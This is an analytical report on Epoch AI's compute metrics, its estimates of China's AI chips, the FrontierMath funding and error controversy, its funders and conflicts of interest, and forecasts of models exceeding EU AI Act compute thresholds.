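Epoch AI converts a chip into H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3. The unit is easy to understand, and Epoch AI says that developers now widely use 8-bit numbers. But it measures the speed on the data sheet, which is a poor guide to memory, the connections between chips or the quality of the software.

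Memory speed and capacity matter most for inference, the use of a finished model to answer questions or do work. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and the chips must read the model's parameters from memory for each one. They can spend much of their time waiting for data, so faster memory helps more than faster arithmetic. AI agents also need a lot of memory because they work through many steps and keep long records of what they have done.

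Counting chips in H100-equivalents can greatly understate their capacity for inference, as Nvidia's H20 shows. Nvidia limited the chip's arithmetic speed to comply with American export controls but gave it fast memory. On paper it has about a seventh of the H100's speed, but Pilz and colleagues note that it performs comparably on some inference tasks. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. That figure is reasonable for estimating how large a model China could train, but it could be far too low for estimating how many users or agents Chinese companies could serve.

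In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which takes memory and communication between chips into account. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year by peak 8-bit speed and 4.6-fold by the index for running agents. Relative to its peak speed, that capacity was therefore about 77% better suited to running agents than a year earlier. If both rates continued for a second year, capacity would have grown about sevenfold by peak speed and 21-fold by the index.

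Peak speed is still a sensible measure for compute thresholds, which count the arithmetic done in training. The index would be more useful to a regulator worried about large numbers of agents acting at once, provided that its weighting of memory and communication matches the work agents do. The index is so new that outsiders have done little testing of whether the weighting matches that work.

### Two estimates of China's compute

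The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and judging whether the restrictions work requires an estimate of how much computing power China has. In April 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk published two independent estimates made by different methods. The authors compared results only after they had finished, and both estimates were about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

The first, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimates supply by adding up chips that China bought legally, smuggled in or made itself, and chips abroad that Chinese companies use through cloud services. Legal purchases, the part of the estimate ChinaTalk trusts most, come to about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000.

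For 2024, ChinaTalk used the Center for a New American Security's median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range of 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, it ran its own simulation, which gave a median of 312,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. Chinese-made chips and foreign cloud services account for the remaining total of about 1.9 million, or two-thirds of the overall total. The 90% range for the overall total is 1.8 to 4.8 million.

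Nick Corvino based the second estimate on demand, calculating how much computing power China would need to train and serve the models it is known to have. Misjudging the number of smuggled chips would make the first estimate wrong but not the second, so their agreement is some evidence that neither is off by a very large factor.

The agreement between the two estimates doesn't make the number precise. If both were unbiased and each had the uncertainty that ChinaTalk gives for the first, they would come within 5% of each other only about one time in ten, so such close agreement is partly luck. ChinaTalk claims confidence only that the figure is right to within an order of magnitude. The two methods could also share an error if both relied on the same assumptions about how Chinese companies use their chips.

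ChinaTalk's result does not independently confirm Epoch AI's work on China, because ChinaTalk took its figures for legal purchases, its unit and its conversion rate for the B200 from Epoch AI. It also divided its total by Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide to get China's share of 14%.

ChinaTalk's percentage is close to the 15% in the cluster data, but it measures something different. Pilz and colleagues counted hardware located in China, including hardware that foreigners might rent, while ChinaTalk counted hardware that China can use, including hardware in other countries. If Chinese companies rent a lot of capacity abroad, the share located in China should be noticeably lower than ChinaTalk's figure, as it is in the customs data.

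Epoch AI's report on smuggling, published at the end of the same month, allows a better comparison. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's compute. ChinaTalk's two medians add up to about 450,000. Epoch AI notes that each group's median lies within the other's range.

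Epoch AI's figures imply a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents. They leave out foreign cloud services, which American rules generally let Chinese customers use, so the two totals would be consistent if China rented about 800,000 H100-equivalents abroad. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much it rents. ChinaTalk gives remote access and smuggling as the main reasons its range is so wide, and argues that the US government should require cloud companies to identify their customers. The companies' records could show how much capacity Chinese customers rent, which customs data and satellite images can't.

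## 2025 and 2026: funding, clients and the FrontierMath dispute

Many of Epoch AI's estimates depend on judgements that readers can't easily check, such as the price of a chip or the utilisation of a training run, so it matters who pays Epoch AI. In November 2024 it announced its best-known project, FrontierMath, a benchmark, or standard test, of several hundred original and very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath, owned the problems and could see most of the solutions, but Epoch AI didn't mention OpenAI publicly until 20 December.

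### How the funding became known

A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI kept the problems private so that AI models couldn't learn the answers in training. The mathematicians who wrote them signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to email problems or edit them in online tools.

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3 and said the model had solved just over 25% of the FrontierMath problems. According to Fortune (2025), Epoch AI had found that earlier models such as GPT-4 solved less than 2%. The same day, Epoch AI revised its paper to thank OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". Epoch AI still didn't say there that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to them.

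In January 2025 an Epoch AI contractor complained about this in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. The contractor believed that even some of the paper's named authors hadn't known who was paying. According to the post, most people involved had thought that only Epoch AI would hold the problems and run the test. The contractor wanted contributors to know, before they agreed to take part, that their work might help a company build more capable models.

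Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied under the post that the organisation had made a mistake. He wrote that the contract had prevented it from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder.

Epoch AI's later official account, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, described a less restrictive contract, under which Epoch AI needed permission to name OpenAI publicly but was always free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. In June 2025 its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that Epoch AI had disclosed the relationship only to contributors who explicitly asked. The contract therefore doesn't explain why Epoch AI left most contributors unaware that any AI company was involved.

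The clarification also stated that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. Under the terms, Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it couldn't share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. For 50 problems, called the holdout set, OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

Besiroglu had presented the holdout set as an existing safeguard. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit at about the same time that his team was still developing it, so the main protection against a contaminated score wasn't ready when OpenAI announced the o3 result. Glazer personally believed OpenAI's score, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

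### What OpenAI could gain from access

According to Besiroglu, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Several commenters wanted the promise in writing. One of the contributing mathematicians doubted that a written promise would help much, since nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company kept it.

*Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, another critical post, argued that access to the problems could help OpenAI even if it never trained on them. A company with the questions and answers can test dozens of small or half-trained models and keep the changes that raise the score, while a rival that relies on Epoch AI to test its finished model gets a single score, too late to guide its research.

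The holdout set can reveal memorised answers, because a model that had memorised them would do better on the problems OpenAI could see than on the holdout problems. But it can't detect whether OpenAI used the benchmark to guide its research, because a model improved that way really would be better at mathematics and would do well on both sets.

OpenAI's Nat McAleese denied that the company had used any FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. One commenter found this plausible because work on the problems had started only around September 2024, which left OpenAI little time. Another wondered why access mattered when OpenAI already had plenty of hard problems to train on. None of the critics showed that OpenAI had trained on the problems.

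Epoch AI published its own test of the released o3 on 18 April 2025, and the score was lower than OpenAI's, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported. The difference doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three other explanations: OpenAI may have used better supporting software, let the model compute for longer, or tested it on a different set of problems (180, compared with Epoch AI's 290).

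By then the initial 25% score had already left an employee of the EU's AI Office "really freaked out", as the employee wrote in a personal capacity in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. The employee asked Glazer about it the next day and found that he was shocked too. The employee later decided that they had both read too much into the score.

### The rules Epoch AI adopted

In January 2025, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access before they took part, and to publish the same information. In June, Sevilla added that Epoch AI would keep ownership of future benchmarks, offer AI companies equal access to them and name the funders before release. He also conceded that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its models' FrontierMath results.

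Epoch AI completed FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems, soon afterwards. It was still produced under the old arrangement, with OpenAI commissioning the problems and being the only AI company with access. But the holdout set was a larger share of the total, at 20 of the 50 problems (40%), compared with 17% of the original 300.

FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch AI launched in July 2026, follows the new rules. Mathematicians haven't solved its problems, so there are no answers to leak. A program called a verifier checks each proposed solution. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI is the sole owner and sells access to the verifiers to any party, but at launch OpenAI was the only buyer. OpenAI could therefore still test its models more often than its rivals, although they were now free to buy the same access.

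### Errors in 42% of the problems

The dispute was about who could see the problems, but eighteen months later many of the problems turned out to be wrong. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI wrote that it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be conservative. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

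The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 problems as corrected and 12 as removed, a total of 147 of the original 350, or 42%. That is more than four times the rate Epoch AI had considered conservative. Error rates were similar for the original 300 problems (43%) and the harder Tier 4 (38%).

Bogaart and colleagues describe the errors as small but critical, and report that correcting them raised every model's score but left the rankings similar. The old scores therefore understated how good AI was at mathematics. Before the correction, AI models had collectively solved 57% of the problems. If most of the flawed problems were among the remaining 43%, the models had failed on many of them because of the errors rather than because the mathematics was too hard.

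There is no sign that the errors or the correction favoured OpenAI, the sponsor. Epoch AI lists a 2026 "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its work for OpenAI, so OpenAI may well have paid for some of the checking. But a model from its rival Anthropic came first on the corrected test.

Epoch AI deserves credit for publishing the error count and keeping the old version available. But outsiders could have found few of these mistakes, because only 12 of the problems are public. Errors in the model database are easier to find because its notes are open. Even so, the FrontierMath audit is a reason for caution about the database's confidence labels. These are also the staff's judgements of how wrong they might be, and the staff were far too optimistic the one time a full review tested such a judgement.

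### The departures to Mechanize

In April 2025 Besiroglu and three other employees left to found Mechanize, a start-up that creates data for training AI to do people's jobs. He announced its aim as "the full automation of all work". Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that the online reaction was hostile. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible’* quotes Besiroglu telling the New York Times that the company wanted a fully automated economy as soon as possible.

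According to Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI*, critics worried that Mechanize would damage Epoch AI's reputation, and one of the research group's own directors joked about getting "a comms crisis" for a birthday present. A reader of Epoch AI's mission statement objected to its assumption that people who know more about AI will make better decisions. Epoch AI's own staff know far more than most, and the reader thought they had just made an incredibly bad decision.

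Sevilla answered the general criticism by saying that Epoch AI employs people with very different beliefs and doesn't try to incubate companies. He pointed out that another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. The reader's objection to Epoch AI's mission is still partly valid, because good data can't settle a disagreement about what is desirable, but it has little bearing on whether the data are accurate.

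The departures matter to the data because staff who expect to start AI companies later may have a reason to favour certain topics or forecasts while still at Epoch AI. Besiroglu co-wrote the 2022 study that founded the model database, and he now runs a company that benefits when investors expect rapid automation. He had no such company when he did that work, and nobody has linked his company to an error in the database. Sevilla also wrote that Epoch AI might negotiate deals with staff who want to make money from work they did there. He promised a fair price but didn't mention any deal with Mechanize.

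### Who pays for Epoch AI

Most of Epoch AI's money comes from philanthropists, although companies attract most of the suspicion. As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $50.1 million in donations since 2022. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $47.8 million of that, or 96%. Its share was already 93% before October 2026, when it made a grant of $22.7 million.

The next largest donors are the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($646,000) and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype ($600,000). The list leaves out gifts under $70,000 and gives no amount for a grant from Schmidt Sciences, so Coefficient Giving's true share is slightly lower.

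About $44.4 million of Coefficient Giving's money is general support, which Epoch AI can spend as it chooses. The rest is for particular purposes, including $2.74 million in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centres. For the tracker, the funder helped decide what Epoch AI would measure but did not determine the results.

Epoch AI also sells research and advice. Its clients include:

- **AI developers:** OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic.
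- **Governments:** the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, its research agency ARIA and the EU's AI Office.
- **Investors:** the hedge fund Bridgewater and Sequoia Capital Global Equities.
- **Research organisations:** METR, Stanford's AI Index and EPRI, an energy research institute.

Epoch AI doesn't publish what its clients paid, and it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. It says it charges at least as much as industry consultants and puts the profit into its public research.

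Client income can't be calculated from the published totals either. Donations dated 2025 add up to nearly $10 million, and Epoch AI reported raising $10.3 million from "donors and collaborators" that year. The difference leaves at most about $27,000 for each of the year's 13 commissioned projects, and less if the total includes small donations or money from Schmidt Sciences. The projects probably brought in more, which would mean that Epoch AI left some fees out of the total or counted them in another year.

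Epoch AI invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares as part of a diversified portfolio. It says gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most, presumably when AI advances quickly. It doesn't list the companies or the amounts.

### The board and the funder's network

In January 2026 the four members of Epoch AI's board were Sevilla, Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Maria de la Lama. Davidson was at Open Philanthropy when he advised the new organisation in 2022, according to *Announcing Epoch*, and Cotra has also worked for that funder. Half the board therefore has a past connection with the source of nearly all the donations, and Sevilla is the director whom the board is supposed to oversee.

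Such ties are common in a small field, and former grantmakers may be well qualified to judge the research. But if the funder and the staff disagreed about a finding, few board members would be independent of both.

Some of the heaviest users of the data have the same funder. Coefficient Giving has supported the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Center for a New American Security and the Institute for Progress, all of which supplied testimonials for Epoch AI. Their citations show that Epoch AI is popular among organisations that one foundation has chosen to support, which is weaker evidence than citations from the same number of unconnected users.

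People and institutions with no obvious need to please that funder also use the data. Hooker, while working for an AI company, used the database to argue against compute thresholds, and the Federal Reserve used it to compare national capacity.

### What each tie could bias

| Tie | What it could bias | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's grants | Which topics Epoch AI studies, and how it presents forecasts | The funder has paid for chosen projects; nobody has shown a distorted figure |
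| OpenAI's access to FrontierMath | Scores of OpenAI's models | Epoch AI accepts that confidence in them has suffered; nobody has shown training on the problems |
| Fees from AI developers | Evaluations and forecasts that affect the clients | Epoch AI has published a poor result for a paying client |
| Fees from governments | Advice that suits what officials already plan | Some of the advice is private, so outsiders can't judge it |
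| AI and chip shares | Estimates of growth and demand | One large estimate was probably too low, not too high |

xAI paid Epoch AI to test its model Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and published a poor score, 2% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath. Technical failures affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI generally counted these as wrong, though a tester trying to please its client could easily have excluded them. One evaluation can't show how Epoch AI treats every client, but it is better evidence of independence than a promise would be.

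Google DeepMind's commission of *AI in 2030* is harder to judge. In the report, Epoch AI found that the obstacles to continued scaling were probably surmountable, which suits a company spending heavily on scaling. But Epoch AI had reached a similar conclusion in its 2024 study of the same question, so the commission doesn't appear to have changed its view.

Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's shipments implied less computing power than the figures Nvidia's chief executive later gave. That is the opposite of the exaggerated demand that owning chip shares could tempt Epoch AI to report.

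None of the criticism of Epoch AI's funding identifies a compute or hardware estimate that a funder or client changed. This is only partly reassuring, because choices such as the assumed utilisation could introduce a small bias that is hard to notice. Detecting it would require comparing many such choices to see whether they skew the estimates in the same direction.

Funding may have more influence on which questions Epoch AI asks than on the accuracy of its figures. An organisation with a different main funder might have spent less on tracking compute and data centres and more on, for example, how AI affects workers. Even if all the figures are accurate, officials would still find it easier to regulate what Epoch AI measures than what it doesn't.

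### Which safeguards outsiders can check

Public data is the easiest safeguard for outsiders to check, since they can repeat many of the estimates regardless of who paid for them. They can't do this with FrontierMath, whose problems have to stay private, or with confidential advice to governments.

The public can partly check whether Epoch AI follows its rule against lobbying, because American charities have to report any lobbying spending in a public tax return. The return also gives total income from services, which would show how much Epoch AI earns from all its clients combined. The related promise not to recommend policies is less clear-cut, since Epoch AI advised the European Commission on its compute threshold.

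Readers can check Epoch AI's disclosures only when another source happens to mention the same relationship. For example, Epoch AI's impact report lists the EU's AI Office among its paying clients in 2025, but the funding page lists work for the office only in 2026. The earlier work may have cost less than $30,000. In November 2024, though, nobody could have told from Epoch AI's public statements that they omitted OpenAI.

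Editorial independence is the hardest to verify because readers can't see any findings that a client persuaded Epoch AI to drop or soften. When choosing partners, Epoch AI asks whether it will have full control over what it publishes. In 2025 Sevilla was wary of testing models before their release because confidentiality agreements might stop Epoch AI from sharing what it learned. The contracts would show whether a client can delay or block publication, but Epoch AI has made public only a summary of its FrontierMath agreement with OpenAI.

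## 2025 and 2026: counting models above the threshold and advising the European Commission

In 2025 several groups of researchers used Epoch AI's database to forecast how many models would exceed the legal thresholds, and all of them expected rapid growth. That October a report for the European Commission, co-written by Epoch AI's director, recommended raising the EU threshold tenfold. It was written by members of a group of experts who had already advised the Commission on its July 2025 guidelines. That advice is the best-documented link between people at Epoch AI and an official text.

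### How to project the number of models

A forecast of this kind needs three inputs: the compute of the largest training run, the distribution of other models' compute below it, and the number of models released each year. Suppose developers release 100 models in a year, the largest uses 10^26 FLOP, and ten of the 100 use more than a tenth of that, so ten models exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If every run uses five times as much compute the next year, a model needs only a fiftieth of the largest run's compute to exceed 10^25 FLOP, so the number of models above the threshold rises even if developers again release 100.

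In April 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning published *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast to 2028. They start from the total computing power used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of an earlier published forecast (3.4-fold) and the growth of training compute in Epoch AI's data from 2017 to 2023 (6.3-fold), with the earlier forecast weighted three times as heavily. They assume that developers will spend 40% of the total on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

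Kumar and Manning then divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023 the largest model in the data was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Models within a factor of ten of it used about 90% of that year's training compute, or 1.22 × 10^26 FLOP. That is enough for eleven models averaging 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the 2023 data contain eleven models in that range. They assume compute will continue to be distributed among model sizes in a similar way. They run the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs, such as the share of training compute that goes to the largest model.

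By the end of 2028, they expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% range, median 165) and between 45 and 148 above 10^26 (90% range, median 81). In the median forecast, the number of models added above 10^25 each year rises from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028.

Some of these models would fall outside the AI Act, for example because their developers never offer them in the EU. But the forecast leaves out companies that may acquire duties of their own by modifying someone else's model.

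Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the largest training run. A rule covering every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far would capture a median of 14 to 16 models each year from 2025 to 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. The number stays roughly constant because the threshold rises as fast as training compute.

As a check, they applied their method to 2020–2023, and all the actual counts fell within their 90% ranges. This supports the forecast only modestly, because they had used data from the same years to set the ranges for several inputs. Comparing the forecast with models released after 2024 will be a better test.

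### Epoch AI's own projection

A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started instead from the largest training run. Its researchers project that run's compute from hardware spending, performance per dollar and training time. They then use the spread in training compute since 2010 to estimate how far other models fall below it, and sample as many models as they expect developers to release.

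In the median scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, and the largest run in 2030 uses a $200 billion cluster. The number of notable models with a compute estimate rises by 18% a year. The researchers first assumed a $300 billion cluster, but lowered the figure when they found that training all the projected models would take too much electricity.

| By the end of | Kumar and Manning, above 10^25 FLOP | Kumar and Manning, above 10^26 FLOP | Epoch AI, above 10^26 FLOP |
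|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | About 30 (10–80 across scenarios) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | Not stated |
| 2029 | Beyond the forecast | Beyond the forecast | Over 200 (60–500 across scenarios) |

Epoch AI's median is higher throughout, and 70% higher by the end of 2027. Its upper scenario is an extreme case because by 2030 it would require about 700 gigawatts of power for training alone, while Epoch AI expects all AI data centres to need around 100.

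In both forecasts, a fixed threshold soon covers many more models, but the forecasts aren't independent evidence because both rely on Epoch AI's set of notable models. They therefore miss models that its staff haven't found or don't consider notable. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP. Only 156 counted as notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. Epoch AI warned that the true number of models trained with 100 to 1,000 times less compute than the largest run could be four or more times its projection.

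The undercount is much smaller near the frontier, because the largest models usually qualify as notable on cost alone. For any fixed threshold, however, the undercount gets worse over time. In the median scenario, 10^26 FLOP is the frontier in 2025 but average for a notable model in 2030, so the projection of over 200 models is probably too low.

The count also depends on how a model is defined. Epoch AI counts training runs, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training V3 further, as one model. A regulator that counted each released version separately would list more models.

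### The report for the Joint Research Centre

The Joint Research Centre is the Commission's in-house science service. From September 2024 to June 2025 it ran a pool of 15 outside experts, in close collaboration with the AI Office, to advise on the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The report on compute thresholds is one of six that resulted. Erben and colleagues, who include Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, and its co-founder Lennart Heim, made four main recommendations about the threshold:

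- raise it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP;
- review it twice a year, with advice from technical experts;
- use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models;
- require developers to estimate training compute by both the hardware-based and the architecture-based method.

They thought that a threshold of 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. But they also wrote that 10^25 "may be reasonable" if the aim was to cover a broader range of models.

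Erben and colleagues' own forecast is a weak basis for choosing a number. Using Epoch AI's data, they projected how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP on three dates up to August 2026, and their estimates run from 25 to 2,007 models, an 80-fold range. They warned that there could be hundreds by 2026, which is above the top of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of that year. But there is a case for raising the threshold even without hundreds of models, because Kumar and Manning's median of 45 for the end of 2025 is already more than twice the number that Erben and colleagues wanted to cover.

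A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have met their target only briefly. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, it covers 7 models at the end of 2025 and 24 at the end of 2026. By the end of 2027, a regulator would need a threshold of 10^27 FLOP to cover only about ten models. The frequent reviews are therefore as important to the proposal as the new threshold.

The report is less consistent about how those reviews should work. In the summary, Erben and colleagues suggest fixed reviews twice a year, but in the main text they lean towards ongoing assessment by a permanent expert body, which could spot trends that occasional reviews might miss and would build technical expertise. They accept that this would leave developers less certain about future rules than fixed reviews would. They also considered linking the threshold automatically to the largest known run, much as Kumar and Manning did, but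 worried that this would make planning harder for developers and give the leading companies a reason to disclose their compute selectively.

### Why the threshold could move either way

As algorithms improve, a regulator has to lower the compute threshold to keep covering models as capable as those at today's threshold. The best estimate in the 2026 international safety report is that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year. At that rate, a model could match a 10^25 FLOP model's capabilities two years later with about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

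A regulator that wants to cover only the most advanced models has to raise its threshold instead. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, a threshold that starts at 10^25 FLOP must rise to 2.5 × 10^26 within two years to stay at the same fraction of their compute. By then, the thresholds needed for the two aims differ by a factor of 225.

Erben and colleagues chose the second aim mainly because a regulator has limited staff. Lowering the threshold would bring in many older models, and each thorough evaluation takes time and expertise. They add that society may adapt to a capability, for example by using AI to defend against the misuse of other AI, so a risky model may become less risky over time.

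The weakness of this approach is that a dangerous capability can stay dangerous after more advanced models appear. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon in 2025, a model trained with less compute but with the same ability would be no safer in 2027, yet it would fall below a rising threshold. Erben and colleagues rely on the Commission's power to classify such models individually. The Act's wording supports their choice of a rising threshold, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

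They also described two developments that could undermine the threshold. Efficiency could improve faster than training compute grows, or developers could keep reusing old models and improve them with further training, using little compute. They saw no sign of the second but noted that DeepSeek had used about 20% of R1's compute for training after the initial phase. They admitted that they probably would not have expected this a year earlier.

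### Which operations count

A threshold also needs rules about which computation to count. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly updates the model's parameters, and computation that produces training material specific to the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and learning from that move took about 10^11, so leaving out the search would miss more than 99% of the compute.

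They would not count the computation used to generate reusable synthetic data, because other developers could use the same data and nobody can easily tell which model produced it. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with Recital 111, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

Developers would report both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate. For 23 models in Epoch AI's data, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The main text of the report recommends combining the estimates with a geometric mean, while the annex recommends a harmonic mean, which is lower unless the two are equal. The choice makes almost no difference for Llama 3.1 405B, but it can matter close to a threshold. Estimates of 0.7 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP have a geometric mean of 1.02 × 10^25 and a harmonic mean of 0.95 × 10^25, so the choice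 of mean would determine whether the model exceeded the 10^25 threshold.

Because a dishonest developer could falsify both estimates, Erben and colleagues suggest other checks, including cloud companies' records, whistleblower protections, estimates from benchmark scores and a database of large computing clusters. Epoch AI already does the last two. If the Commission adopted these suggestions, it would have more reason to buy or use Epoch AI's data.

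### What the Commission put in its guidelines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) came out on 18 July, two weeks before the obligations took effect. They set out how the Commission will interpret and enforce the AI Act, though they don't bind developers. Their annex explains how to estimate training compute.

| Question | Erben and colleagues' advice | Commission's guidelines |
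|---|---|---|
| Threshold for systemic risk | Raise it to 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP, as in the Act |
| Estimation method | Report both estimates and average them | Choose any suitable method |
| Permitted error | A margin, with no figure for the total | 30% of the reported estimate |
| Synthetic data | Leave out if reusable | Count unless the data are publicly accessible |
| Failed experiments and safety tests | Leave out | Leave out |
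| When to estimate | Before training, once resources are committed | Before the large pre-training run |

Both documents use the same two formulas, count every operation equally regardless of number format, and treat direct parameter updates as the core of training compute.

The most important difference is the rule on synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training text and uses only the best ten, the Commission wants it to count the computation for all 100. This can decide whether a model is above the threshold. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 400 billion active parameters needs about 8 × 10^24 FLOP to generate 10 trillion tokens. If a developer used that text to train a new model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the total under the guidelines would be 1.3 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Erben and colleagues' rule would count only the 5 × 10^24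 FLOP used for training, which is half the threshold.

Erben and colleagues also differ from the Commission on models assembled from existing ones. They discuss a developer who combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. They would count only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP. The Commission wants developers to include the compute behind all the combined weights, which would seem to make the total 10^26 FLOP.

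The 30% margin is much narrower than the factor of three that Epoch AI allows for its "Confident" estimates, which is appropriate because developers have their own records. But a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may still have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the 10^25 threshold. Developers can also choose their estimation method, so one whose two estimates fall on either side of the threshold has a reason to prefer the lower one. It would have to document its assumptions but not report the other estimate.

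Guidelines can only interpret the Act, and changing the threshold takes a delegated act, so the absence of 10^26 from the guidelines doesn't show that the Commission rejected the experts' advice. The Commission did leave out other things it could have included, such as a request for both estimates and a fixed timetable for reviewing the threshold.

In the same guidelines, the Commission set a lower threshold for the wider category of general-purpose models. It will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The annex supports this threshold with estimates for eight unnamed models, most with one to four billion parameters.

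### How much the experts influenced the guidelines

The Commission states in the guidelines that it took account of input from the Joint Research Centre's expert pool. The centre's editors confirm that the experts contributed during the public consultation, which ran from 22 April to 22 May 2025, so their input came before the Commission settled the text, although the centre's report was published afterwards. The Commission's statement documents that it used the input, which is much stronger evidence than a citation in a background section.

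It doesn't show which rules came from the experts, let alone from the two with ties to Epoch AI. The expert pool had 15 members, and the Commission also consulted the public, the member states and other specialists. The two estimation methods were already public, as OpenAI had used them in 2018. Erben and colleagues based their measurement rules on earlier guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and Commission officials could have read that guidance themselves. For the architecture-based formula, the guidelines cite a 2020 paper on scaling laws.

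According to a footnote, the Commission had proposed a different figure for general-purpose models in the consultation, but changed it to 10^23 FLOP because it came to see some of its earlier examples as unrepresentative. These were small models that universities and nonprofits had trained purely for research. The footnote doesn't credit anyone with suggesting the change.

The experts therefore plausibly influenced the annex as a whole, though their influence on any particular rule is unproven. Where the two texts differ, as on synthetic data, the Commission clearly made its own choice or followed the wording of the Act.

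### Epoch AI's rule against policy recommendations

Epoch AI says that it makes no policy recommendations, but its director co-wrote a report that states "We recommend adjusting the threshold to 10^26 FLOP". The two are formally compatible because, according to a disclaimer in the acknowledgements, authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by any author's organisation. The list of authors also gives no affiliations. Heim was already working elsewhere by 2024.

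Readers therefore can't tell whether Sevilla personally supports 10^26, and they shouldn't describe it as Epoch AI's position. But his expertise and his job are hard to separate. Four of the report's charts use Epoch AI's data, and the AI Office was a paying client of Epoch AI in 2025. An official who read the report would reasonably assume that Sevilla, as head of the organisation behind much of its evidence, had no strong objection to its main recommendation.

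Epoch AI's own projection stays closer to the rule. Epoch AI concludes that policymakers would need either to expand regulatory capacity or to change the threshold over time, and leaves that choice to them. It thanks an official at the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for his input throughout the project, and Alexander Erben for comments on a draft. Some of the same people thus contributed to the projection and the report to the Commission, which is another reason not to count the two documents as separate confirmations.

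### The debate about revising the EU threshold

France and Germany were already pressing for a higher threshold before the experts' report appeared. Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 30 July, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, that they wanted to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September. It preferred to keep the change separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules, because it could change the threshold on its own.

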